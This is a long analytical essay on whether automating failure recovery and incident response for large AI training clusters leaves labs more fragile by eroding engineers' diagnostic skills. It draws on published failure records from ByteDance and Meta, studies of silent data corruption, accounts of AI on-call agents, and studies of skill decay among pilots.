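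MRC, a network design that OpenAI spent two years developing with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, shows how much such work can achieve on a training cluster. Before OpenAI introduced it, a job would fail if the link between a GPU's network interface and the nearest switch failed. In one arrangement, each interface connects to eight separate networks instead of one, so a broken link removes an eighth of the interface's capacity and the job continues. OpenAI also turned off the protocol that switches had used to work out routes for themselves, because subtle failures in switch software could be hard to diagnose. The sender now writes the route into each packet, and the switches follow fixed tables. During one recent training run, OpenAI had to reboot four switches and didn't need to coordinate this with the teams whose jobs were running.

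Engineers no longer need to know how to diagnose those routing faults, because the faults no longer occur. The earlier comparison of hours saved by automation with hours lost to fading skills omits this benefit, since it counts only failures that happen. Prevention may also preserve some skills, because engineers can't design a network to avoid a failure without understanding how the network fails.

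An aviation experiment that Bainbridge cites gives the argument some support. During emergencies in the aircraft itself, pilots with an autopilot reported more planning, presumably because they didn't have to fly by hand and could think about other things. But when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, pilots with an autopilot reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was already dealing with the problem. Automation can therefore give people time to think, but they may not use it to think about what the machine is handling.

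Companies may not use the time AI saves to prevent incidents either. Palcuie explains that a small team traditionally looks after a critical system, rather than 50 or 100 senior engineers who each take a turn once a year, because people who get paged often have a strong reason to fix whatever keeps paging them. If AI deals with the pages, they lose that reason. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, reports in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that a joint venture of the carmakers Rivian and Volkswagen used Devin for initial investigations and moved several engineers back to product work. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it doesn't prevent incidents.

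OpenAI's network also gives this objection some support. During training, OpenAI sometimes saw several links fail briefly each minute, with so little effect that repairing them wasn't urgent. This is harmless as long as enough spare paths remain, but it shows how people pay less attention to a failure once software can work around it. OpenAI also credits its design to what it learned from building and maintaining three earlier generations of supercomputers. Its engineers knew which problems to prevent partly because they had spent years dealing with them. Engineers who start on a cluster that mostly repairs itself will have to learn about these problems in some other way.

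### Writing the knowledge down

A lab that stores what its experts know loses less when they forget it or leave. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes the most detailed attempt to do this. For several months, Claude has been the first responder when something breaks in the company's continuous-integration system, which tests every code change before engineers merge it. Engineer Sachin Malhotra built the agent.

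Fixed rules still raise the alerts. Claude then checks each alert against criteria in an instruction file to decide whether to page a person or wait until morning. One criterion might be to page someone if more than 2% of requests fail for longer than five minutes outside a planned release, and otherwise only to make a note. When a new service starts, Claude also uses the service's first few days of data to suggest better alert rules, because people find it hard to choose good thresholds in advance.

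When an incident opens, a coordinating agent starts several sub-agents, each of which investigates one source of evidence, such as the logs, the measurements, recent code changes or the chat channels where engineers discuss incidents. The coordinator combines their findings into a report. Claude's first analysis arrives after a median of 14 minutes, and in the quickest cases it identifies the cause within four. For most fixes, it writes a code change, which the engineer on call reviews and releases.

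The agents work from written guides. One guide, for a single class of bug, is 617 lines long and contains every step Malhotra takes in a typical investigation. He made it by working through a real incident with Claude and then having Claude write down what they had done. After each incident, Claude also adds the cause, the fix and anything surprising to a file of lessons, which it reads at the start of every investigation. When a pattern keeps recurring, the team moves it into the guide. Malhotra's favourite entry describes his own mistake of forming a theory from a settings file before looking at the measurements.

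This is a company's account of its own product, published with a kit for customers who want to build the same thing. It also concerns software testing, not training runs. In the article's opening example, about 44 tests had stopped running, and a colleague fixed the problem by reverting a setting. A fault in a training run can leave thousands of GPUs idle and may have no setting to revert. The 14 minutes is the time Claude takes to produce an analysis, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often that analysis is right. It says that Claude isn't always right the first time and that "human intuition and experience matter".

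Other teams store knowledge in similar ways. Kiro's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* describes an agent at Amazon's cloud business that, at the start of each new session, receives every correction engineers have made to it. The team has collected hundreds of corrections over thousands of investigations. On Microsoft's training cluster, the agents described in *SIGMA* turn newly diagnosed faults into detection rules. A lesson an engineer learns from an incident normally reaches only the colleagues he tells, and he may have forgotten it a year later. Once it is saved in a file, it reaches every later investigation, even after he has left.

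Still, Bainbridge doubted that written procedures could cover every possibility, and she noted that companies expect the operator to handle whatever the procedures miss. Novel incidents are by definition among those cases. The 617-line guide also exists only because Malhotra already knew how to investigate that kind of bug. If Claude handles the next kind from the start, it can write the guide itself, but the team will then need someone who can judge whether the guide is good.

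Palcuie, who works at the same company, says that Claude's incident reports tend to settle on one cause when there were several, and that Claude lacks the unwritten history of a system, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. He has seen unchecked reports spread through a company until people lost track of what had really happened. His team therefore tells Claude to mark anything uncertain, and doesn't treat a report as official until a person has resolved every mark. The file of lessons in Malhotra's system seems to have weaker protection, since Claude adds to it automatically and reads it before the next investigation. A wrong lesson could mislead many investigations before anyone noticed.

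Rachleff and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They write that companies used to compensate for weak models with essay-length runbooks, but these techniques stop helping as models improve and may even get in the way. If they are right, labs need their experts' written knowledge less, but only because the models can infer most of it.

### Partial automation as a passing stage

The boldest argument is that engineers' skills won't have time to matter. Palcuie explains the stages of automation with a scheme that the Society of Automotive Engineers published in 2014 for self-driving cars. For incident response, he asks who notices the problem, who mitigates it, who works on prevention, and what range of systems the arrangement covers. He leaves out level 0, which has no automation.

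| Level | What happens in an incident |
|---|---|
| 1 | Software gives people some help with noticing that something is wrong. |
| 2 | Software notices problems reliably and raises alerts. People carry out the mitigation and write all the fixes. |
| 3 | People and AI respond together. |
| 4 | AI responds without people. |
| 5 | An agent can do this for any team, and learns an unfamiliar system by itself. |

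Palcuie puts current practice at level 3 and compares level 4 to a robotaxi. The ironies Bainbridge described arise at the middle levels, where people still have to take over. At level 4 nobody takes over, so recovery no longer depends on whether anyone has the skill to do it. How long labs spend at the middle levels is therefore crucial. If they reach level 4 within a few years, most of the engineers who once restarted runs by hand will still be working, and their skills will have lasted as long as they were needed.

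Clusters have in a sense already reached level 4 for some failures, since software on Microsoft's cluster resolved 98% of hardware failures without human help. For a fault that nobody has seen before, the same cluster may be at level 3. The argument therefore depends on agents getting better at handling unfamiliar failures, and its supporters can find some encouragement in the events of 2026. In February OpenAI described people using Codex to debug a training run. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. That could mean watching the run for failures or judging the new model's answers, and the latter would have little to do with operators' work.

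By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, able to choose its own research questions, by March 2028. Such a system could probably look after its own training runs too.

Agents also have advantages over people in monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people could hardly do. In *Agentic Monitoring*, the software engineer Congdon (2026) argues that agents can watch every measurement all day and investigate several explanations at once. He built a prototype in which one agent reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan, conventional software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates whatever turns up. The prototype found faults in systems that he didn't understand at all. He also quotes a team at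 Anthropic that assigns one copy of Claude to each component of its system to watch for anything strange. The team says the copies notice subtle problems, and that its ordinary alerts seem crude by comparison. Both examples are from ordinary software, but a program that can watch charts without tiring would be just as useful for noticing that a training run had quietly slowed down.

Cognition reports the best test result. Rachleff and colleagues write that Devin found the cause and fixed the problem in every case of a benchmark based on real incidents. One customer, AngelList, let Devin handle half of its incidents from start to finish, but not the rest. A perfect score also mostly shows that the benchmark has become too easy. Palcuie complains that such tests give a model a neatly packaged problem, unlike what an engineer gets at 3 a.m. He said Claude could not replace the people on call,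 and offered as proof that his team was still hiring. His talk came out shortly before GPT-6 Astra, so it may understate what current models can do. But Congdon, who wrote in October and is far more optimistic, still thinks a person who understands a system deeply may sometimes find a problem faster than an agent.

The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* found in November 2026 that researchers now test how well agents diagnose real incidents from AI clusters, but not how well they fix them, which Level 4 requires. An agent could therefore do well in these tests by naming the right cause, even if it would then restart the wrong machines.

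The comparison with cars is also less encouraging than it looks. The levels date from 2014, and when Palcuie gave his talk in London twelve years later, driverless taxis there were still on trial. Software may well progress faster, since an agent doesn't need a new vehicle for every improvement. But the levels show only the order of progress, not its timing, and a lab that stops training its engineers because it expects level 4 will be badly placed if level 3 lasts ten years. Labs may not want full automation, either. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who says the real challenge in automating research is to keep people "a part of the continued improvement process". People who judge whether a run should continue will need to understand a lot about it, even if they never repair anything.

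### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Which failures are left to people, and what do they cost? If most of them are hangs that end when software removes a few machines, a lab can afford slow diagnosis. If they are mostly slowdowns and corrupted numbers that nobody has noticed, weaker engineers could cost it weeks of training.
2. Does diagnostic skill fade when machines do the routine work? It may not fade much if restarting jobs never taught engineers a great deal, or if designing more reliable systems teaches them the same things.
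3. Can agents diagnose failures they have not seen before? If they can, engineers' skill is only a reserve. If they can't, the lab depends on that skill in exactly the incidents where written guides are of least use.
4. Can engineers keep in practice, and at what price? A lab that can train people cheaply on simulated or deliberate failures can automate the rest without losing much.

Automation leaves a lab more fragile only if four things are all true: the remaining failures are expensive, staff lose skill, agents can't make up for that loss, and practice costs too much or doesn't work. If even one is false, that could be enough to prevent most of the harm. However, the four are likely to be related, because a failure too strange for an agent to handle will often also be expensive and hard to rehearse.

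## Which failures are left to people and what they cost

How much harm weaker engineers do to a lab depends on how many failures still reach them and how much training time each one wastes. ByteDance has published the most detailed records, which cover 778,135 training jobs over three months (Wan et al.).

### ByteDance's incident records

The listed incidents total 55,365, so at least 93% of the jobs had none. Most jobs must therefore have been small or short. Explicit failures made up 72% of the incidents, and about half of those failures were CUDA errors, which come from NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Implicit failures made up 11%: 5,506 hangs, 442 slowdowns and 148 invalid loss values. The other 17% were restarts that engineers chose to make. Excluding those restarts, implicit failures made up 13% of incidents.

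Implicit failures are harder to diagnose, but people didn't necessarily have to deal with them. Wan and colleagues write that their software identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in the same period, which is 1,599 fewer than they list. The difference is probably a row they left out of the sum, not failures that people had to find themselves, because they list exactly 1,599 errors for InfiniBand, the network that joins the servers.

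They also list what ended each incident in two long jobs, both run on 9,600 GPUs. One job trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

| What the software did | Dense model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a faulty machine and restarted | 128 | 71 |
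| Removed a group of suspect machines and restarted | 15 | 9 |
| Undid a recent code change | 12 | 14 |
| Installed a code or data change that engineers had requested | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

Excluding requested changes, which aren't faults, the dense job had 155 faults and the mixture-of-experts job had 94. Implicit faults made up 27 (17%) of the dense job's total and 22 (23%) of the mixture-of-experts job's, compared with 13% across all of ByteDance's jobs. The largest runs may therefore produce more hard cases than the company-wide average suggests.

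People don't appear in the table, but they may still have had work to do. Wan and colleagues include only incidents that their software resolved, so a failure that it passed to an engineer would be missing. The table also has no row for failures that ended with a simple retry, which accounted for 23% of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs. Many failures could be missing. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a 9,600-GPU job would have had about 410 unexpected interruptions in three months, compared with the 155 faults here. ByteDance's hardware may instead have been more reliable, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

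The table also covers only mitigation. In 26 cases, undoing a code change ended the failure, but the team that wrote the code still had to look for a possible bug while training continued on thousands of GPUs.

In ByteDance's 19 largest jobs, removing a machine, retrying and undoing code ended 64% of failures, and replaying the job on separate groups of machines ended another 1.2%. Wan and colleagues don't say what ended the remaining 34%. People may have handled anything from none of the failures to about a third, because the list omits at least one important automatic method, removing a whole group of suspect machines, which ended about 10% of the faults in the dense job. That range is too wide to support either side of the argument. The sample may also be small, since all four percentages fit a total of 163 failures or a multiple of it. If the total was 163, replaying the job solved only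 two cases.

### Meta's counts and a smaller cluster

Meta's count for Llama 3 is more than two years old, but it is still the lowest published figure for human work on a large run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned and 419 unexpected. Only three needed significant manual intervention, which is 0.7% of the unexpected ones.

That figure probably understates how much diagnosis people did. Meta attributes 54 of the interruptions to software bugs and 6 to silent data corruption. A restart can get the run going again after either, but it doesn't fix the bug or identify the faulty chip, so somebody must have done some of that work outside the three cases. The count also leaves out GPUs that slowed the run without stopping it. Meta built tools that ranked suspicious communications between GPUs, and engineers then usually found the slow one by investigating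 the top few. The figure of three is therefore good evidence that software restarted the run nearly every time, but weak evidence about who found the causes. (Meta also gives faulty GPUs as 148 interruptions and 30.1% of the total, although 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably the mistake.)

A later run at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 678 unexpected interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues describe a different mix of causes. Faulty GPU computation fell from 35% of interruptions to 7% after Meta dealt with specific kinds of failure and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Numerical errors and silent data corruption together caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, whereas silent data corruption had caused 1.4% in the Llama 3 run. The newer category also includes invalid loss values, so part of the rise may be due to labelling.

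Salpekar and colleagues single out these 37 interruptions as the ones that automation handled badly. Engineers often had to investigate by hand, and finding a cause took between several hours and several days. They traced all 37 to seven servers. This fits Bainbridge's description of the work that remains for people, because Meta's engineers had found ways to prevent the most common problem or automate its handling, and the interruptions that still needed them were uncommon and slow to diagnose.

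On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, people restarted training in 17 of the 21 cases where it resumed after a failure. The automation only retried the same job, which doesn't fix a persistent fault. Hardware logs were also less useful than at ByteDance. Of 21 faults that the report examines, only 10 came with an error code that pointed to the faulty server. Of the other 11, four were slowdowns and four were never explained.

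Manual recovery on this cluster took up to 53 hours. The longest delays came at night and on weekends, when nobody was there to respond quickly. Better diagnostic skill would not have shortened the wait for someone to respond.

People therefore handled under 1% of recoveries at Meta and 81% on the smaller cluster. The two reports count different things, and one covers very few cases, but the gap is so large that the amount of work left to people must depend heavily on how much recovery software a company has built.

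### How much practice is left

The fault counts from ByteDance's dense job give an estimate of how quickly practice disappears. If eight engineers shared the rota equally, with one engineer on each fault, each would handle about 19 of the 155 faults in three months if all were fixed by hand. If software handled the explicit faults, each engineer would get three or four of the 27 implicit ones. ByteDance's software resolved those 27 as well, so an engineer there would get almost no practice at mitigation from the faults in the table.

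The number of engineers and the idea that only one person learns from each fault are both assumptions. If two engineers were always on call together, as at Reflection, each would see twice as many faults. The amount of practice also depends on the type of model. The mixture-of-experts job had 22 implicit faults in a single month, so its engineers would have had about 2.4 times as much practice per month as those on the dense job. Wan and colleagues explain that this kind of model needed many custom optimisations, such as hand-tuned GPU code, which made restarts and code reversals more likely.

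Larger clusters could restore much of the practice that automation takes away from engineers. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, or about 7,200 in three months. If software resolved 99% of them, 72 would remain, or nine for each of eight engineers. That is more than twice the number they would get from all the implicit faults in ByteDance's dense job. The 1% is an assumption, but it is close to Meta's experience on 32,000 GPUs, where there were 678 interruptions and seven faulty servers needed difficult investigations.

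Bainbridge's argument is therefore weaker for a lab whose clusters grow as fast as its automation improves than for one that keeps running jobs of the same size while its software gets better. An engineer also may not learn something new from each of the nine failures. Someone who meets the same faulty server five times will learn less than someone who works on five different faults, unless the first four diagnoses were wrong and the engineer finds out why.

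### What a stopped run costs

When a synchronous run stops, it wastes GPU-hours equal to the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they stand idle. Wan and colleagues give average recovery times for several symptoms in their two long jobs. Recovering from a CUDA error took 93 seconds, which wastes about 250 GPU-hours on 9,600 GPUs. Recovering from an invalid loss value took 4,289 seconds (about 71 minutes), which wastes about 11,400 GPU-hours on the same number of GPUs. The slowest recovery from an invalid loss value took two hours and would have wasted 19,200 GPU-hours.

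An invalid loss takes so long to resolve because the software has to check several possible causes. It first tests the GPUs and the network. If it finds nothing, every machine runs one training step of a small reference model on the same input, and the software removes any machine whose output differs from the correct one. It goes on to retries, code reversals and replays only if all the outputs are correct. The software can usually skip most of these steps when a failure is explicit. When a GPU becomes unavailable, for example, recovery takes ten seconds on average.

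Wan and colleagues started the clock only once the software had located the fault, so those times don't include the search for it. The dense job's effective training time ratio gives a fuller estimate. It reached 97% at best, so the job lost at least 3% of three months, or about 65 hours. If the 175 incidents in the table account for all of this lost time, the average incident took up about 22 minutes, or 3,550 GPU-hours. If the table omits many incidents, the average was lower.

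Rare failures can also account for a large share of the total time lost. Across all of ByteDance's jobs, CUDA errors were 135 times as common as invalid loss values. But if every incident had affected a job of the same size and taken the average time for its type, CUDA errors would have taken only about three times as much time in total.

We can put a rough limit on how much GPU time poor diagnostic skill could waste in failures of this kind. ByteDance's engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand, and a delay of an hour and a half on 9,600 GPUs would waste 14,400 GPU-hours. Suppose engineers had lost so much skill that each of the 27 implicit faults in the dense job took an extra hour and a half. The job would have wasted another 390,000 GPU-hours, just under 2% of its total. Most labs would want to avoid that, but it would hardly ruin a run. A lab can therefore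 tolerate engineers who are rather slow at diagnosis, as long as the failure stops training cleanly and the repair works.

### When stopping is not cheap

The calculation above assumes that each fault stops the run once, but many faults recur. The seven servers at Meta caused an average of more than five interruptions each before engineers dealt with them. On the 504-GPU cluster, one job trained successfully for 25 hours and then failed 30 times in a row, because the software kept retrying it under the same conditions. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that all the unsuccessful retry sequences together used about 35 GPU-hours and 2.7% of training time. Those two figures agree only if the 35 hours are hours of the whole job, which would be about 16,800 GPU-hours on the 480 GPUs it used. Somebody who recognised after the third attempt that the fault was permanent could have prevented much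 of this waste, but so could a rule that stops retrying after three attempts.

Silent data corruption is more serious, because stopping the run may not undo the damage. The large labs report it at similar intervals. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that Google encountered it every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and that Meta encountered it six times in 54 days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents at ByteDance in 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to one every eight days on 9,600 GPUs.

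ByteDance found nearly twice as many incidents per GPU-hour as Meta had during the Llama 3 run. The hardware may have been worse, but a better detector could also explain the difference. Lei and colleagues built a program that checks selected computations while training continues. It uses checksums for matrix multiplications and compares results that the training software computes twice anyway. When something looks wrong, the program repeats the computation at a time when the GPU would be idle anyway. Most of the 18 incidents had not triggered the usual alarms for invalid values. After the program was deployed, other methods found only one more incident, which is encouraging, though those methods miss many faults themselves.

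These faults are hard to reproduce. On one GPU that had already corrupted data, Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and the loss went wrong only once. The fault also appeared only when the numbers in the computation fell within certain ranges. An engineer who tested this GPU for an hour and found nothing could easily have returned it to the cluster. All 18 incidents came from permanent defects that recurred on the same devices, so the GPU would probably have corrupted another run.

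The symptoms can mislead engineers as well. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. In one case, a GPU miscounted how much data each part of a mixture-of-experts model should receive. The job later crashed at a correct line of code with an error about mismatched sizes, so engineers suspected a bug. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers often spend days or weeks on such searches and consider the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

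In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the third and fourth. A software bug would usually cause trouble at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. After four of the later runs also had jumps, at different steps, they took the servers offline. This diagnosis required skill that doesn't depend on remembering commands, because the engineers had to know how a software bug normally behaves and notice that this fault behaved differently.

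Testing every GPU in advance would not have replaced that judgement, because a GPU that passes its tests may still be defective. Zheng and colleagues report that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool missed 30%. The figures may differ because the two teams used different tests on different devices.

### Corruption that reaches the checkpoints

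When corruption has gone unnoticed for a while, engineers have to decide how far back to restart. Wang points out in *SCOUT* (2026) that the newest checkpoint may be corrupted even though it saved without errors, while going further back throws away good work. Discarding one week of training on a 9,600-GPU job would lose 1.6 million GPU-hours, as much as about 6,500 average recoveries from CUDA errors.

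No public account describes a lab that had to discard a week of training for this reason, and many corrupted values probably do no harm. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small language models 7,664 times with simulated hardware faults. To make the faults realistic, they simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 GPU, recorded how each defect changed the results, and made the same kinds of changes during training. Depending on the number format and the model, between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model about as good as one trained without faults. When faults occurred in 1% of training steps or fewer, the final quality was no different from normal.

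In some of the other runs, silent corruption left the loss curve looking normal while the model's parameters moved further and further from those of a fault-free run. Tyagi and colleagues call this pattern gradual drift. When they tested some of these models on two language tasks, the models answered less accurately. *TrainSDC* (2026) likewise warns that corrupted values can enter the parameters while the loss shows no obvious anomaly. An expert watching the loss curve would see nothing wrong, and couldn't start diagnosing the fault until a program or a later test of the model revealed a problem.

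The experiments used models of up to 355 million parameters on 16 GPUs. In a run on 10,000 GPUs, a faulty GPU contributes a much smaller part of each update, so its errors may matter less. But when training used the FP16 number format, the larger of the two models suffered somewhat more lasting damage than the smaller. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in a frontier model.

Finding a defective GPU may take more computing than repeating the training it spoiled. Zheng and colleagues estimate both amounts for a GPU that produces a wrong result in one out of every 1,000 replays of the computation that exposed it. Repeating the affected training would take 1.5% of the computing used in a full run, while finding the GPU by the usual method of replaying the job would take 29%. For a GPU that fails once in 10,000 replays, the search would take nearly three times as much computing as a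 full run. At that point it makes sense to remove a large group of suspect machines instead, as ByteDance does with hangs.

Better software has made the search much faster. Zheng and colleagues built a system that splits a job into two copies, gives both the same data and checks whether their results match exactly. This works only if the training software always produces the same output from the same input, which ByteDance achieved with almost no loss of speed. The system then compares the faulty part of the job with a healthy part, layer by layer, until it finds the first wrong number. It has handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. Wang's system helps with choosing a checkpoint. It repeats some of the computations on equivalent GPUs during training and treats a checkpoint as safe only if enough of the repeated results matched.

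Continuous checking also seems worthwhile. The detector that Lei and colleagues built slows training by 0.86%. Over 35 million GPU-hours, this comes to about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 16,700 for each incident it found. A 9,600-GPU job uses that much in 1.7 hours, so the detector saves compute overall if an undetected incident would waste more than 1.7 hours of training on average. Some incidents would waste nothing, but a single search lasting several days would waste more training time than the detector uses over many incidents.

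Silent corruption is therefore the strongest published example of an expensive failure that needs skilled people, and software has begun to handle it too. Without that software, a lab depends heavily on engineers who will suspect the hardware early. Once it has the software, it needs them mostly for corruption the software misses, which will be rarer and harder to recognise.

### When the diagnostic tool causes the fault

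In one case at ByteDance, testing the machines slowed down a job. Engineers had locked the GPUs to a certain clock frequency, which determines how fast they compute. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool removed this lock as a side effect, so some GPUs ran at a lower frequency than intended and slowed the whole job.

The usual procedure could have made this worse, because ByteDance's software runs the same tool on stopped jobs when it looks for faulty hardware. Stopping the run to investigate the slowdown could therefore have removed the lock again. Replacing the slow machines would not have helped for long either if the new ones had to pass the same test. An engineer had to consider that the tool might be responsible, which is difficult for anyone who has come to trust its results. Wan and colleagues mention this case only briefly and don't say how long the slowdown lasted or what it cost. The case shows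 that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

### Why novel incidents keep appearing

New kinds of failure keep appearing because clusters and training code change all the time. If both stayed the same, engineers would gradually write rules to handle most failures, and novel incidents would become rare. Wan and colleagues describe a typical training run as five stages: small tests, training on general text, training on more specialised data, training on longer documents, and an optional final adjustment. Each stage can need different code. When ByteDance first introduced its code for training on long documents, several failures followed, and the effective training time ratio of its two long jobs fell slightly. Small tests beforehand can't catch every such failure, because some appear only at full scale.

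On the 504-GPU cluster, a job that should have started in minutes took more than eight hours to start on 60 servers. Tests with two to four servers had shown no problem. The training software was supposed to read data in large, continuous blocks, but the storage system received a great many small, scattered requests instead. Each server's traffic looked normal on its own, but the combined requests overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files.

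Five organisations ran that cluster together, and no single team could explain the delay from its own measurements. The teams found the cause after putting the application, scheduler, network and storage data on one timeline, and then cut the starting time to under eight minutes. One person's diagnostic skill would not have been enough, because nobody had all the evidence, but the teams still needed people who understood each part of the system well enough to recognise what was odd about it.

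New hardware brings new kinds of failure. In Meta's later run, devices attached through PCIe, the connection inside a server, caused 18% of interruptions, up from a negligible share before. Some of these interruptions came from a firmware bug that stopped solid-state drives from writing any more data. Meta's existing automation found and removed the affected servers, because recovery software can handle a failure with a new cause if the symptom is familiar. People still had to find the firmware bug, but the run could continue while they looked for it.

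A cluster can also develop new faults as its hardware ages, even when nobody has changed anything. Zheng and colleagues found that only a quarter of the silent corruption cases appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, while 40% appeared after about a year. The supplier's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

Some novel incidents have administrative causes. After a hardware replacement on the 504-GPU cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the servers could not rejoin. The job needed 60 servers, and automatic retries failed for hours because too few were available. A team would probably not think to write a rule for this until it had happened, though the rule itself is easy to write. The operators fixed the problem permanently by switching to a licence that can move between machines.

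Novel incidents will therefore probably continue as long as labs keep changing their models and machines. But most of the incidents described here were new only the first time they happened. A lab's exposure depends on how often new kinds of failure occur, and no company has published a count of them.

### Records that would settle the question

The published tables mostly list failures by symptom or by the component at fault. To show how many failures are left to people, a company would need to publish every failure in a run, including those its software could not resolve. For each failure, the record would need to show whether anyone was paged, who got the run going again, and whether anyone later found the cause. It should list the hours people worked separately from the hours GPUs stood idle, because a four-day investigation may cost less than an hour of lost training. It should also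 show whether the fault resembled an earlier one and whether it came back.

Reflection's count of 99 failures comes closest, since it separates most of the failures that automation resolved from those in which automatic recovery failed. But it covers one stage of one run and doesn't say how many hours of work the failures took people. A series of such records over several years, from clusters of known size, would show whether each engineer gets fewer difficult failures as automation improves. If the hours of idle GPUs per difficult failure also rose while the failures were as hard as before, that would be the first direct evidence from training clusters that automation leaves labs more fragile.

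## Whether diagnostic skill fades when machines do the routine work

Automation can leave each engineer with fewer difficult failures to diagnose, but that matters only if engineers need those failures to become good at diagnosis or stay good at it. The best evidence on this comes from pilots, doctors and programmers, and it may not apply to engineers who run clusters.

An engineer may handle a failure badly because his skill has faded, because he never had it, or because he doesn't know what has been happening in the training run. Each explanation needs a different test and remedy.

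| Problem | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Experienced engineers score lower than they once did, after a period with little practice | Regular practice |
| Skill never acquired | Newcomers who learned with automation score lower than newcomers who learned without it | Newcomers diagnose some failures themselves |
| Loss of situation awareness | Engineers do worse when they take over suddenly than when they have been following the run | Better logs, alerts and handovers |

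Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a reviewer who defers to the machine has another problem, automation bias. It can affect people who have kept their skills and fully understand the situation. So if a study finds that people perform worse when working with automation, they haven't necessarily lost skill.

### What airline pilots forget

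The study closest to an operator's work, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. They flew with the automation on and then with parts of it off, next to a copilot who followed their orders but gave no advice.

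The 16 pilots flew mostly well by hand, though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering display turned off. While approaching the airport area by hand, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Navigation was much worse. None of the pilots practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer. All but one could still tune the beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should have broken off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot made no errors. The serious errors happened when pilots didn't check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

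Casner and colleagues also turned off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced three faults. The pilots noticed that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases but found the cause in only 37. When one heading indicator gave a false reading, six pilots never visibly checked it against the other, working indicators in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

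These results suggest that the thinking part of flying suffers more than hand control, which would be a concern for cluster engineers, whose work is nearly all thinking. But the study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept navigating by hand. Navigating without a computer may simply be harder than flying without an autopilot. Three of the pilots also did not report much initial training with puzzling instrument readings, so part of the problem may be that they never acquired the skill.

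Casner and colleagues rely on a 1971 experiment for evidence that skills actually decay. Researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. This forgetting followed a complete break from flying, whereas automation usually leaves people with some practice.

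Other studies make hand-flying look less durable. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, nearly all chosen at random. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but had each made only about three landings in the previous month, against about 17 for each first officer. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed further from the approach path than their licence allows. However, the captains were 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. The licence limit is also stricter than the one Casner and colleagues used for course errors, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

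*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) dealt with the problem of age and rank by testing four groups of randomly selected pilots, 126 in all, made up of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet best predicted how accurately they flew by hand, and recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience or time since flight school. The pilots may have differed in more than their practice, however, and hand control hardly matters on a cluster. Still, the results suggest that a senior engineer's long experience may protect against skill loss less than colleagues assume.

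Engineers' own opinions wouldn't be enough to show whether they could still diagnose faults themselves, because they may overrate their skills. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline licence. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues point out that the pilots had rated their own skills higher than that.

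### Doctors who used AI on some days

The most widely discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

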